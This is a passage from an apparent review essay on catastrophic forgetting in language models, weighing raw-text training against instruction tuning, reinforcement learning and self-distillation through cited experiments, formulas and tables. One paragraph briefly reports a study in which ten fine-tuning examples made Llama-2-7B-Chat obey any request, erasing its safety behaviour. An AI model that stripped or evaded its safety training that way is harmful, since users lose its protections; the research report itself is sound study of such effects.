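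There is stronger evidence that raw text taught the model the wording of the passages. Choi divided the perplexity on a paraphrase of each passage by the perplexity on the original. This ratio was 2.20 before training. At the highest learning rate, it rose to 2.94 with raw passages and 2.47 with questions and answers, so the raw-text model had improved more on the exact sentences than on the same facts in other words. A low training loss on raw text can therefore overstate how much a model has learned, which complicates comparing forgetting at equal levels of learning.

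### The same loss for every format

In *Comparing Knowledge Injection Methods for LLMs in a Low-Resource Regime*, Abonizio, Almeida and colleagues (2025) did hold the loss constant, using plain next-word prediction throughout. They trained the chat version of Llama 2 7B on 117 recent news articles and varied the extra text they added: simple paraphrases, rewrites in three styles, generated questions and answers, or instructions written by a model built for that purpose. They added between one and 40 variations of each article, then tested the model on the news and on seven standard benchmarks of common sense, science and reading.

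Rewrites that included questions and answers taught the model more of the news than rewrites without them, and led to similar scores on the old benchmarks. The purpose-built instructions caused the largest drop on those benchmarks and taught the model little more than the plain articles did. Both kinds of question-like text used the same loss formula and source articles. The quality of the text is a likely reason for the difference. Because the articles were long, Abonizio and colleagues could show the instruction writer only one example, although its creators had found that several worked best.

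This experiment also shows that benchmark scores can mislead. After a small amount of training, accuracy on the old benchmarks rose for all the methods that trained on news text. Abonizio and colleagues suggest that the scoring method was responsible. It compares the probabilities the model assigns to the listed answers, which may favour base models over chat models. If so, training on a little raw text would raise a chat model's score by making it more like a base model, even if it became a worse chatbot.

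They also tested a version with no training, in which a search tool placed a news article in the prompt before every question. This lowered accuracy on the old benchmarks more than every training method except the purpose-built instructions. The irrelevant articles presumably caused the drop, which could not have been forgetting because the model's weights had not changed.

### Counting the answers that flip

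The broadest comparison is in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, by researchers at the University of Tübingen and its AI centre. They took nearly 30 pairs of published models, in which the second model came from further training of the first, and tested both on the same questions from 12 public benchmarks. They did not rely on average accuracy because learning one fact, such as the name of a US president, does not make up for forgetting another.

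They therefore define forgetting, $F$, as the share of all questions that a model answers correctly before the later training and incorrectly after it. Changes from incorrect to correct count as improvement. On multiple-choice tests, some of these changes come from lucky guesses.

To estimate the luck, the researchers assume that a model either knows an answer or picks at random among $k$ options. Let $a$ be its accuracy and $x$ the share of all questions that it gets right by guessing. Every wrong answer is then a failed guess. A guess fails with probability $(k-1)/k$, so there is one lucky guess for every $k-1$ failed ones:

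$$x = \frac{1 - a}{k - 1}$$

A chance flip requires a lucky guess before training and a wrong answer afterwards. If these two events are independent, the expected share of chance flips is

$$F_{\text{chance}} = \frac{1 - a_{\text{before}}}{k - 1} \, (1 - a_{\text{after}}),$$

and the corrected score is $F_{\text{true}} = \max(F - F_{\text{chance}},\, 0)$.

Suppose accuracy on a four-option test falls from 80% to 70% and no answers flip from wrong to right, so $F$ is 10 points. Lucky guesses made up $0.20/3 \approx 0.067$ of the original answers. Multiplying that by 0.30, the share of answers that are wrong afterwards, gives 0.02, or 2 points. Subtracting this from $F$ leaves 8 points of forgetting. The researchers use the same example and report about 6 points, but their formula gives 8.

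The correction is probably too small, because the independence assumption is doubtful. It implies that a question the model first got right by guessing has only a 30% chance of being answered wrong after training. But the model will often still have to guess at that question, and a guess among four options is wrong 75% of the time. If all the earlier guesses remain guesses, the chance term is $0.067 \times 0.75 = 0.05$, and forgetting accounts for only 5 of the 10 points. The published figures probably count some unlucky guesses as forgetting. This should matter less when comparing two later models trained from the same base model, since both comparisons start from the same lucky guesses.

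In one such case from the study, Alibaba further pre-trained its Qwen2.5 base models on a very large body of code-related text to make Qwen2.5-Coder, and instruction-tuned the same base models to make Qwen2.5-Instruct.

| Size of model | Right to wrong: code pre-training | Right to wrong: instruction tuning | Wrong to right: code pre-training | Wrong to right: instruction tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
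| 3 billion parameters | 6.8 | 8.5 | 5.1 | 10.5 |
| 7 billion | 7.6 | 8.2 | 6.2 | 11.0 |
| 14 billion | 8.0 | 8.0 | 4.2 | 8.9 |
| 32 billion | 6.4 | 6.7 | 5.1 | 8.2 |

These figures are percentages of the questions, after the correction for guessing. Pre-training on code caused slightly less forgetting at three of the four sizes, but the difference exceeded one percentage point only at 3 billion parameters. Instruction tuning produced many more new right answers. The researchers think much of that gain reflects better use of existing knowledge, since an instruction-tuned model needs less help from the prompt.

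The two models had similar total losses, but the losses were distributed differently across subjects. At 7 billion parameters, the code model forgot more common sense (9.0 points against 5.4) and more mathematics (7.4 against 4.2). The instruction-tuned model forgot more in the "knowledge" group of tests (15.0 against 6.0) and in the "culture" group (16.5 against 10.9). These group names are loose, since "culture" consists of two tasks, on sports and film recommendations, and "knowledge" includes counting objects and answering questions about children's stories.

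This comparison uses the same base model and questions throughout, but little else is the same. Code and instructions differ in content as well as format, and the amounts of training also differed. So did the prompts, since the base and code models saw a few solved examples before each question, whereas the instruction-tuned models received the question in chat format with no examples. When the researchers gave the code models the chat format too, forgetting appeared to be much larger, mostly because the models buried their answers in computer code. Using identical prompts would be unfair in a different way, because base models are not built for chat.

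The subject of the raw text mattered more than the choice between raw text and instructions. Qwen2.5-Math, which started from the same 7-billion-parameter base model and trained further on mathematical text, forgot 12.9 points overall and 20.0 in the liberal arts. Its overall loss was 5.3 points larger than the code model's, while the code model and the instruction-tuned model differed by 0.6 points.

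Forgetting varied just as widely among models trained on written answers. It was 2.6 points for LIMO, a 32-billion-parameter model tuned on a small set of reasoning examples, and 28.8 points for OpenMath2, an 8-billion-parameter model tuned on a large set of mathematics problems. Further training seems to have changed INTELLECT-2, a reasoning model, very little, so its score of 1.3 points gives a rough idea of how much of any score is noise.

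### BERT after labelled tasks

For BERT-style models, training on labels does use a different loss formula from training on raw text, and the closest comparison is between two separate studies. Cossu and colleagues trained BERT and RoBERTa on raw physics abstracts. *Investigating Forgetting in Pre-Trained Representations Through Continual Learning* instead trained them on sequences of four or six labelled tasks, such as rating reviews, sorting questions by topic and judging whether one sentence follows from another. At each new task, it compared the model with a fresh copy trained on that task alone. Both studies therefore measured how well a model learns something else after such training, when all its weights can change.

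BERT averaged 0.4 to 0.9 points below the fresh copy, depending on task order, and RoBERTa averaged 0.7 to 1.8 points below. In Cossu's experiments, training on raw abstracts lowered BERT's score by 0.4 to 0.6 points and RoBERTa's by 0.5 to 0.7. The tasks, data and amount of training all differed, so the small difference between the two sets of figures means little. By this lenient measure, neither kind of training harmed BERT much.

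Labelled training may damage RoBERTa's frozen features more than raw text does. Researchers trained small classifiers on the model's last layer to answer questions about grammar, such as whether the subject of a sentence is singular or plural. After labelled training, BERT lost between 3% and 6.5% of its original accuracy on these questions, and RoBERTa lost between 17% and 20%, depending on the task order. After training on raw abstracts, RoBERTa lost about 5% of its accuracy at detecting swapped words and improved slightly at identifying the depth of the grammatical tree. This comparison is only weak evidence, because the two studies used different classifiers and trained them on different amounts of data.

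One labelled task, CoLA, had the opposite effect. It involves judging whether a sentence is grammatically acceptable. When BERT trained on CoLA after three other tasks, it regained much of the grammatical knowledge it had lost, and on some tests it did better than the original BERT. When CoLA came first, BERT's scores on all seven language tests rose above their starting levels, then fell as it trained on the other tasks. Training on labelled data can therefore strengthen a model's general knowledge of language if the task depends on that knowledge. Training a model to sort questions by topic does not preserve its ability to count nouns, because the task doesn't require it.

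### Why estimates run from 3 points to 33

*SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning*, by a team at the University of California, Santa Barbara, reports an average loss of 33.2 points. This seems to contradict the single-digit figures for most of the models in the Tübingen study. Both studies tested several of the same fine-tuned models. The Tübingen figures are 8.4 points for OpenThinker3-7B, 3.9 for s1.1-32B, 2.9 for OpenThinker2-32B and 2.6 for LIMO. These four are also among the eight mathematics models in the Santa Barbara study. Those eight lost between 19 and 40 points on average, depending on the test.

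Most of the disagreement comes from what the tests count as a success.

| What the model must do | Fine-tuned for | Before (%) | After (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obey checkable instructions, such as a length limit | Mathematics | 71.3 | 52.7 |
| Begin the answer with the word for "answer" in the right language | Mathematics | 90.6 | 50.2 |
| Answer questions about an English passage, or recognize that it gives no answer | Coding | 86.1 | 62.5 |
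| Judge statements about actions and plans | Coding | 77.0 | 65.9 |
| Reply in the language of the meal description | Nutrition | 77.3 | 1.9 |
| Recognize that a text is not about food | Nutrition | 98.8 | 22.6 |

Several of these tests measure whether a model still follows the user's instructions. A model that solves a problem in Swahili correctly but introduces its answer in English fails the second test, even though it hasn't forgotten Swahili or mathematics. The Tübingen benchmarks are mostly multiple-choice, and a model can answer correctly while failing to follow other instructions. Losses of behaviour still matter, and people who use chatbots will notice them. In the Santa Barbara study, the drop was smallest on the test about actions and plans, which has yes-or-no answers.

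Format doesn't fully explain the gap. The coding models lost 23.6 points on the passages even though another language model judged their answers, so a misplaced letter or an odd layout wouldn't necessarily have counted against them. The scoring formula doesn't explain the gap either, because the Santa Barbara team measured the net change in each score, and a net loss can't be larger than the share of answers that flip from right to wrong.

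The average loss of 33.2 points also depends on which models and tests are included. It is a plain average over 11 tests, two of which apply only to three nutrition models. The Santa Barbara team trained these models for ten passes on 40,000 English meal descriptions, and one of them responded to "Hello, world!" with a carbohydrate estimate. Such narrow training is a poor guide to the effects of broad instruction tuning. Without those two tests, the average loss is 23.7 points.

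The Santa Barbara study did not include versions of its models trained on raw text, so its average is not evidence that labels or instructions cause more forgetting than raw text. The average is also not comparable with the half-point that RoBERTa lost on tweets, which Cossu and colleagues measured after retraining.

### A matched experiment

A fair test on BERT-style models would need very little new work. Cossu and colleagues trained RoBERTa on physics abstracts both with masked words and with field labels, but they didn't run the tweet test on the labelled version, which scored 19.95% on the physics fields. Fine-tuning both versions on the same tweets would compare the two objectives while keeping the starting model, the text and the test the same. Both versions should first reach the same accuracy on physics abstracts.

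Chatbots need more versions, each of which should start from the same model and cover the same facts:

| Version | Training text | Tokens that count in the loss |
|---|---|---|
| A | The original documents | All |
| B | Prose rewrites by one language model | All |
| C | Questions and answers by that language model | All |
| D | The same questions and answers as in C | Answers only |

A difference between A and B would come from the rewriting, and a difference between B and C would come from the question format. Only the comparison of C with D isolates the effect of the loss, since the text is identical. The experiment would have to leave general instructions out of all four versions or mix them into all four in the same way, which Ovadia and colleagues did not do.

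The experimenter should save each version of the model at many points during training and compare forgetting at equal scores on the new facts. Training each version for the same number of steps would not be enough, because raw articles and instructions taught the facts about the invented companies so unequally. The experimenter should then test old facts and instruction following without retraining the models, using more than one style of prompt. Several runs of each version would show how much the results vary by chance.

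Part of this may require no further training, because the 525 models that Chatterjee and colleagues trained include pairs that, like C and D, differ only in whether the prompt counts in the loss. Those models could be tested for forgetting.

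## Why might the training objective affect forgetting?

Researchers have offered four explanations, and not all of them imply that self-supervised training has an inherent advantage. Training on labels may reward a model for learning too few features. Adding a new output layer may damage the features in the layers beneath it. Forgetting may depend on how much training changes a model's predictions, whichever loss is used. Or the model may keep its old knowledge but stop using it to answer questions. The first two explanations are plausible for image classifiers and BERT-style models. For chatbots, the evidence better supports the other two, and neither implies that training on raw text inherently protects against forgetting.

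### Labels reward few features

To sort film reviews into positive and negative, a model has to recognize approval and disappointment, but it doesn't need to know who directed the film. Predicting hidden or next words requires broader knowledge, because the missing word could be a name, a date or a verb. If this difference causes forgetting, self-supervised training should keep its advantage in every fair comparison, regardless of the output layer or how far training moves the weights.

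The image experiments give this idea some support, since Marczak's plain supervised networks had features with little variety. But adding a projector while keeping the same labels made the features more varied and reduced forgetting. The argument also has a gap, because a loss that doesn't reward a feature doesn't penalize it either. The feature should fade only if it depends on weights that training changes for other reasons.

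In the experiments of *RL's Razor*, reinforcement learning caused much less forgetting than supervised fine-tuning. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, a program marks each one right or wrong, and training makes the right ones more likely. A single mark carries much less information than a written solution, which supplies a target for every word, so the result is evidence against the idea that forgetting is caused by training signals with little information. Reinforcement learning also changed the model's features less. On random Wikipedia paragraphs, the features' similarity to those of the original model, measured with a variant of CKA, was 0.94 after reinforcement learning and 0.56 after supervised fine-tuning, although both models had learned the new task about equally well.

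If narrow training targets cause forgetting, adding next-word prediction to supervised fine-tuning should reduce it. However, in one experiment that used substitute text, adding next-word prediction increased forgetting. Narrow targets are also an unlikely cause of forgetting in chatbots, because chatbots are trained on whole answers.

### A new head distorts old features

Training corrects the large early errors of a classifier's random new head by changing the features as well as the head. Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*, worked out the effect for a linear network. A matrix $B$ turns each input $x$ into features $Bx$, and a head $v$ turns the features into one number, $v^\top Bx$. With training inputs in the rows of $X$, correct answers in $Y$ and squared error as the loss $L$, the gradient for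 the features is

$$\nabla_B L = 2v\,(XB^\top v - Y)^\top X.$$

The bracket contains the errors, so the features barely change if the head already fits the data. Because of the final $X$, the features change only for the kinds of input that occur in the training data. The head adjusts to these changed features, while the features for other inputs stay the same.

Suppose the correct answer is $3(x_1 + x_2)$ and pre-training has already produced the ideal feature, $x_1 + x_2$. In the new training examples, $x_2$ is always zero. If only the head trains, it reaches 3 and the model is correct on every input. If the head starts at zero and everything trains together in very small steps, the head ends at about 1.59 and the feature becomes $1.88x_1 + x_2$. The model still answers the training examples correctly, because $1.59 \times 1.88$ is about 3. But for an input with $x_1 = 0$ and $x_2 = 1$,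 it answers 1.59 instead of 3.

As a remedy, the theory suggests fitting the head first with the features frozen, then training the whole network. Kumar and colleagues tested this approach on ten image datasets, starting from networks with good pre-trained features.

| Average accuracy (%) | Images like the training data | Images of a different kind |
|---|---|---|
| Head only | 83 | 66 |
| All weights at once | 85 | 59 |
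| Head first, then all weights | About 86 | About 69 |

Fitting the head first made the later changes to the features 10 to 100 times smaller. The problem depended on good starting features and a large difference between the two kinds of image. With weaker features or two very similar datasets, training all the weights at once could do better than training only the head.

Kumar and colleagues tested the new task on unfamiliar images rather than retesting an old one, so their results don't measure forgetting. But the drop in performance has a similar cause, since fine-tuning damaged useful pre-trained features. If this explanation holds for BERT, masked-word training should be safer because it keeps the original task and output layer, and fitting the classifier's head before fine-tuning should remove much of this advantage.

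A randomly initialized output layer can't explain forgetting in chatbots, because instruction tuning keeps the model's existing output layer. Keeping the original training objective also doesn't reliably prevent forgetting, since Llama 2 lost its in-context learning ability early in continued training on Basque text.

A chat model has been through pre-training and then instruction tuning, so it is also unclear which objective counts as its original one. Next-word training on documents continues the pre-training objective but drops the instruction-tuning one. *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* compares chat models, before and after such training, with the base models they came from. The training documents in this comparison are 5,000 synthetic news-style passages.

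| Model and test (%) | Base model | Chat model | Chat model after the documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B: following instructions | 57.2 | 80.7 | 65.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B: hard mathematics | 27.4 | 49.9 | 24.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B: coding | 56.1 | 78.7 | 69.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B: hard exam questions | 42.1 | 42.9 | 38.3 |
| Qwen3-8B: varied reasoning problems | 56.5 | 47.4 | 53.9 |
| Qwen3-8B: hard exam questions | 47.4 | 34.7 | 26.9 |

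Scores generally fell most on the skills that had improved most between the base and chat versions. Qwen3-8B even got better at reasoning problems, where its base version had been stronger than its chat version. Across the seven tests, the correlation between the earlier gain and the later loss ranged from 0.56 to 0.98, depending on the model. Part of that correlation is built in, because the gain and the loss are both calculated from the same chat-model score, so an unusually high score would inflate both. Scores didn't always drift back towards the base model's, though. On exam questions, Qwen3-8B moved further away from its base version (last row). Still, returning to the oldest objective clearly doesn't protect what a model learned from a newer one.

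### How far the predictions move

Perhaps the loss matters only through how much it changes the model's predictions. The KL divergence measures that change. Take a base model that expects "tea" and "coffee" equally often after some phrase, and a training text in which "tea" follows 60% of the time. Putting the text's probabilities first, the divergence is

$$0.6 \log\frac{0.6}{0.5} + 0.4 \log\frac{0.4}{0.5} \approx 0.02 \text{ nats},$$

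where a nat is the unit that goes with natural logarithms. For a text that splits 95 to 5, the same calculation gives 0.49 nats, about 25 times as much. The order matters. *RL's Razor* puts the base model's probabilities first and the trained model's second. If training brought the model's predictions fully into line with the text, the two distances would then be 0.02 and 0.83.

The calculation is the same whether the words come from an article or from the answer to a question. If forgetting depends only on how far a model moves from the base model, two training runs that end equally far from it should cause equal forgetting, whatever their objectives.

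In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics, chemistry questions and the use of software tools. They tried dozens of settings and tested each model on six unrelated benchmarks. In supervised fine-tuning, the model imitated solutions by other models, such as DeepSeek R1 in mathematics and GPT-4o in chemistry. This lowered benchmark scores, most sharply after training on mathematics. Reinforcement learning rewarded only correct answers and had no penalty for moving away from the base model, yet benchmark scores hardly changed. A curve based on the KL divergence between the trained and base models, measured on the new task, accounted for 71% of the variation in forgetting.

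To run many more trials, they trained a small network to recognize clothes and to tell even digits from odd ones. Any even digit counted as a correct answer for a picture of an even digit, so the network could label the pictures correctly in many ways. They then trained the network further on the digits alone, about 500 times with each method, and measured how well it still recognized clothes.

| Measure of change | Share of the variation in forgetting it explains ($R^2$) |
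|---|---|
| KL divergence, base network first | 0.96 |
| KL divergence, trained network first | 0.93 |
| Change in internal features | 0.52–0.55 |
| Change in weights | 0.34–0.58 |

Two arbitrary ways of labelling the digits gave different amounts of forgetting for the same accuracy, but both fell on the same curve when forgetting was plotted against KL divergence. The team also computed the set of correct labels closest to the network's original predictions. Supervised training on those labels caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning did. At least in this small network, forgetting depended on which of the correct labels the network had to learn, rather than on the use of labels itself.

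### Training on the model's own answers

Reinforcement learning usually changes a model less because it reweights answers the model already gives. Suppose a model answers a question correctly 40% of the time, in full sentences 30% of the time and with a bare number 10% of the time. Keeping only the correct answers gives a 75–25 split between the two styles. *RL's Razor* proves that filtering this way gives the distribution closest to the original model among those that are always correct. The KL divergence from the original model, with the new distribution first, is 0.92 nats. It would be 2.30 nats for a model trained to give only the bare number, which is also always correct but abandons the original model's usual style. The proof that reinforcement learning reaches the closest solution relies on assumptions that real networks don't generally meet.

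One method in the chemistry experiments nearly isolates the effect of who wrote the training text. The model repeatedly wrote answers and trained on the correct ones with the ordinary supervised loss. It forgot roughly as little as it did with full reinforcement learning. Training on other models' right and wrong answers gave results closer to those of ordinary supervised fine-tuning, so learning from wrong answers didn't explain the reduced forgetting.

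In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) reached a similar conclusion with four Llama and Qwen chat models of 1 to 8 billion parameters. They trained the models to follow instructions, answer exam questions or solve arithmetic puzzles, and then tested the other skills, along with mathematics and safety. Reinforcement learning produced high scores on the new tasks without noticeable losses elsewhere. Imitating answers by a 70-billion-parameter Llama model sometimes taught instruction following better, but it weakened other skills much more.

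Training on text close to a model's own writing can still change the model a lot, because a fixed text keeps pushing it in the same direction as it changes. When Chen and colleagues collected correct answers from the starting model and trained on that fixed set, the model forgot much more than with reinforcement learning. Having the model write a new set before each pass through the data reduced forgetting substantially. In *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities*, chat models rewrote news-style passages in their own words and were then trained on the rewrites. Qwen3-8B scored 49.9% on instruction following after this training, compared with 75.5% after training on the original passages and 85.5% before any training.

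Chen and colleagues also offer a theory that uses KL divergence as the training objective, between the model and a target, instead of as a distance from the base model. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), supervised training corresponds to forward KL, which draws samples from the target, and reinforcement learning corresponds to reverse KL, which draws them from the model. Chen and colleagues simulated a model as a curve with one or two peaks that had to cover a new peak while still covering the old one. With a single peak, the supervised version lost 0.64 of its overlap with the old peak and the reinforcement version lost 0.70. With two peaks, the supervised version lost 0.12, while the reinforcement version moved one peak to the new target and left the other largely in place.

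The result therefore depends on the model having a separate peak to move. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) derives a more extreme version, in which supervised training on only new data eventually reduces the old behaviour's share to zero. Mixing in old examples prevents this. But the paper's reinforcement-learning target explicitly includes the old behaviour, so part of reinforcement learning's advantage comes from the choice of target.

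Next-word training on raw text counts as supervised training in this comparison. It uses the same loss as instruction tuning on written answers, and the model didn't write the text in either case, so under this theory it should not reduce forgetting any more than instruction tuning does.

### Doubts about distance

The case for training on a model's own answers is weaker than it looked in 2025. Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026), in *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, reran several of the earlier experiments with gentler settings. Chen's supervised fine-tuning had caused the most forgetting in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained on exam questions. In the rerun, ordinary supervised fine-tuning matched reinforcement learning on those questions, with essentially no loss of other abilities.

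They also compared supervised fine-tuning with self-distillation, in which a copy of the model is given a worked answer and guides the model's own attempts. For each method, they chose the settings with the best balance of gains and losses. The table gives their results for Qwen2.5-7B in percentage points.

| New task | Supervised: gained / lost elsewhere | Self-distillation: gained / lost elsewhere |
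|---|---|---|
| Chemistry | 34.6 / 1.4 | 37.0 / 3.2 |
| Software tools | 28.5 / 2.7 | 28.5 / 2.1 |
| Bar exam | 23.3 / 9.9 | 26.7 / 5.4 |

Training on the model's own attempts helped on the bar exam. When forgetting was limited to three points, self-distillation gained 18.5 points there and supervised training gained 7.3. On the other two tasks, supervised training did about as well as self-distillation. This undermines the claim that a model must train on its own outputs to avoid forgetting, but not the claim that forgetting depends on how far training moves the model's predictions, since gentler training may have moved them less.

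*RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* (2026) gives a theoretical reason why the link between KL divergence and forgetting could reverse, as it often did in the small test on biomedical documents. The paper shows mathematically that forgetting on an old task is limited when the model's predictions on that task's own text change little. KL divergence measured on the new text is a good substitute only if the two kinds of text are similar. For example, a model's predictions about proteins could stay almost unchanged while its way of solving equations shifted, and a measurement on biomedical papers would not detect that shift.

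Limiting the distance doesn't always help either. In *SelfAug* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), training Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to answer questions from retrieved documents cut its instruction-following score from 71.9% to 48.8%. A penalty on changes to the model's predictions for the prompt did help there: the score fell only to 62.1%, and the model did slightly better on the new task as well. But when Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was trained on the news-style passages, it scored 64.9% on instruction following with a similar penalty and 68.1% without it.

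The source of the training answers still seems to matter. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) trained two models on answers from Qwen3-32B. Gemma-3-12B-IT forgot much more broadly than Qwen3-14B-Base, which is from the same family as the teacher. That fits the distance explanation, although Gemma was already a chat model and so had abilities to lose that the base model lacked.

Reinforcement learning can still cause severe forgetting. *CFA* (2026) found that four text-only models trained this way lost at most 7.2% on any single benchmark, but models that handle both images and text had severe losses on some tests. A model that forgets little may also have learned slowly. *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) found that reinforcement learning preserved more of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct's internal circuits than supervised training did, but the model took longer to learn the new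 science questions.

### Knowledge that is hidden

A model can also fail an old test because it no longer responds to the question in the right way. If so, its score should recover without being taught the facts again. Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025) tested this with invented biographies in *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*. They taught a model facts about 100,000 people, trained it to answer questions about them, and then trained it on facts and questions about 20,000 new people.

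Within 150 steps of this last stage, accuracy on the original people fell from nearly 100% to about 10%. Zheng and colleagues then retrained copies of the model on questions about half of the original people and tested them on the other half. A copy taken at step 150 scored close to 100%, and one taken at the end of the stage scored 96%. The retraining contained no facts about the people in the test, so the model must have retained those facts from before.

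Their second example is less conclusive. Training Llama-2-7B-Chat on ten examples designed to make it obey any request cut its safety score from 100% to zero, and then training it on ten refusals raised the score to about 99%. The old safety training may well have survived, but a model that had learned to refuse everything would also have scored well.

Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, traced how facts can become hidden. In their example, a model first learns about people from two lists of cities, then about new people who all come from the second list. Because the questions are similar, each update for a new person also pushes the model's answers about the old people towards the second list. Recall of people from the first list collapses. It partly returns once the model has learned the new people, even though the old people never reappear in training,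 and then slowly declines. When Palit and colleagues subtracted the shift common to all the old facts, the collapse disappeared and only the slow decline remained.

They found a similar collapse in OLMo 2 1B, a language model trained on real text. Its recall of old facts recovered when the new facts were about invented people with random answers, but not when it learned the manufacturers of real products. A product's type gives a clue to its manufacturer, so the shared shift stayed useful for the new facts. In both cases, removing one direction from the change in each weight matrix restored most of the old facts, while removing a random direction of the same size had no effect.

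Recovering an ability that seems lost doesn't always require changing the weights. Palit and colleagues cite Kotha, Springer and Raghunathan (2024), who used a different prompt to restore abilities that fine-tuning seemed to have removed. But some forgetting is real. In the biography experiments, the slow decline came from changes specific to each fact, and nothing reversed those changes.

All of these facts came as ordinary sentences or as questions and answers, so new training can hide old facts even without class labels. The hiding depended on how narrow the new answers were. A few labels are an extreme case of narrow answers, while a broad collection of documents is close to the opposite. Training on raw text might therefore seem to cause less forgetting in tests without retraining, but lose most of that advantage after a short refresher. Documents about a single subject could hide old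 facts just as labels do.

### Where the explanations disagree

| Cause of forgetting | When self-supervised training should forget less | Evidence that is hard to explain |
|---|---|---|
| Labels reward few features | Always, even when both models have moved equally far | Reinforcement learning supplies less information per answer than written solutions but usually causes less forgetting |
| A new head or a change of objective | Only when it continues the model's original objective | Llama 2 lost in-context learning with the same loss and output layer |
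| The distance predictions move | Only when it moves them less | On biomedical documents, larger distances often went with less forgetting |
| Old knowledge becomes hidden | When its targets are more varied and the test allows no retraining | Some facts erode and do not return |

Cossu's language experiments don't distinguish between these explanations, because all four predict mild forgetting when a model gets masked-word training on English prose and is retrained before most of the tests. Chat models trained on documents are more informative. Qwen2.5-7B's instruction following dropped 15 points after such training, which is hard to explain if predicting text protects a model simply by requiring many features.

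The explanations can also be true together. Distance measures how much a model has changed, whatever the cause, and a randomly initialized head or an abrupt switch to Basque could move the predictions a long way. Shenfeld and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know the mechanism by which a larger shift on the new task damages old abilities.

A matched experiment with raw text and questions could also show whether the training objective affects forgetting apart from how far the model moves. It would compare copies that had moved equally far from the starting model, as measured on both prompts from the old tasks and the new text. If the copies trained on raw text still forgot less, distance would not fully explain the difference.

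## Which training conditions decide how much is forgotten?

Training on raw text can leave a model's old abilities almost intact or damage them badly, even with the same loss, model and type of schedule. In *Simple and Scalable Strategies to Continually Pre-train Large Language Models*, Ibrahim, Thérien and colleagues pre-trained a model with 405 million parameters on the Pile, then trained it further on either newer English text or German text. Perplexity on the Pile rose from about 9 to 11 after the English text and to 35 after the German. The learning rate and the share of old text in the later training also have large effects. Model size and spare capacity matter too, but much of the evidence for this comes from very small models.

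### Spare capacity

A network can store only a limited amount of information. Earlier research put the limit for language models at 2 to 4 bits per parameter, so a model with 6 million parameters can hold roughly 1.5 to 3 megabytes. Once that space is full, the model can store new information only by losing some of the old.

In *Forgetting in Language Models*, Marek, Cho and colleagues tested this idea with two models of that size. One had trained on 20 tokens per parameter, the upper end of the range that makes the best use of computing power, and the other on 17,000 tokens per parameter, or about 100 billion tokens in total. Developers train some small models this heavily because small models are cheap to run afterwards.

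The researchers then trained both models on Spanish, penalizing each for changing its predictions on text it had generated earlier. The lightly trained model improved in Spanish without getting worse in English. The heavily trained model got worse in English as it learned Spanish, and a stronger penalty preserved more of its English but made it learn less Spanish. Models of this size also failed to reach a low loss in both languages when trained on a mixture of the two from the start, so learning the languages one after the other wasn't the only obstacle.

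The penalty was essential to preserving English. When it was weak, all the models in a larger set of experiments reached the target loss in Spanish but forgot English severely. Spare capacity makes it possible to learn Spanish without losing English, but ordinary next-word training on Spanish doesn't ensure this.

Marek and colleagues inferred their models' spare capacity from model size and pre-training loss, without measuring how much information the models had stored. Most of the models had at most 46 million parameters.

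Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, found a related problem in a larger model. They instruction-tuned copies of OLMo-1B saved at different points in pre-training. The base model kept improving with more pre-training, but the tuned versions got worse once pre-training passed about 2.5 trillion tokens, or about 2,500 per parameter. Compared with the version tuned from the 2.3-trillion-token copy, the version tuned from the 3-trillion-token copy scored up to 3% lower on a test of chat answers and about 2% lower on standard benchmarks.

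A model with 7 billion parameters showed no such decline at up to 3 trillion tokens, which fits the capacity explanation because that is only about 430 tokens per parameter. However, the OLMo-1B checkpoints came from a single run with a falling learning rate, so they differed in learning rate as well as in the amount of training text.

To remove that difference, Springer and colleagues pre-trained small models of 15 to 90 million parameters from scratch, each with a complete learning-rate schedule. When they added the same amount of random noise to the models' weights, perplexity on web text rose more in those that had trained for longer. Longer training had made the models more fragile. Competition for space between old and new knowledge can't explain this result, because noise contains nothing to learn.

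Their theory shows how this can happen in a two-layer linear network that learns features one at a time, starting with the strongest. Let $\sigma_n$ be the strength of feature $n$, $d$ the width of the network and $\gamma^2$ the variance of the noise. Learning the feature removes $\sigma_n^2$ from the loss, but it also gives the noise something more to damage, which adds $2d\gamma^2\sigma_n$. In the idealized case, the expected loss after adding noise therefore changes by

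$$(2d\gamma^2 - \sigma_n)\,\sigma_n.$$

Suppose $2d\gamma^2 = 1$ and noise is added to the network's weights after training. Learning a feature of strength 3 then lowers the loss measured after the noise by 6, while learning one of strength 0.5 raises it by 0.25. Late in pre-training, only weak features remain to be learned, so further training increases the loss after noise even though it still improves the original network.

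Real training had a similar effect. When the researchers fine-tuned the small models on mathematics, code or questions at a fixed learning rate, the models with longer pre-training forgot more. Choosing the best learning rate for each new task kept performance on web text from eventually declining for two of the six datasets. Much of this fine-tuning used labels or written answers, so the fragility is not specific to fine-tuning on raw text.

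### Model size

The best-known early evidence that larger models forget less comes mainly from image classifiers. In *Effect of Model and Pretraining Scale on Catastrophic Forgetting in Neural Networks*, Ramasesh, Lewkowycz and Dyer (2022) pre-trained Vision Transformers on 14 million labelled photographs. They taught each model to recognize five kinds of object, then five others. The smallest model, with 5.7 million parameters, lost about 6.5 points of accuracy on the first group while learning the second. The largest, with 86.7 million, lost less than half a point.

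Larger models forgot less than smaller ones only if they had been pre-trained. Among ResNets trained from scratch, size made little difference, and all forgot more than pre-trained ResNets that had started with the same accuracy on the first task. Pre-training without labels, using SimCLR, also reduced forgetting. This supports the claim that pre-training protects a model from forgetting, but it doesn't show that the pre-training has to be self-supervised.

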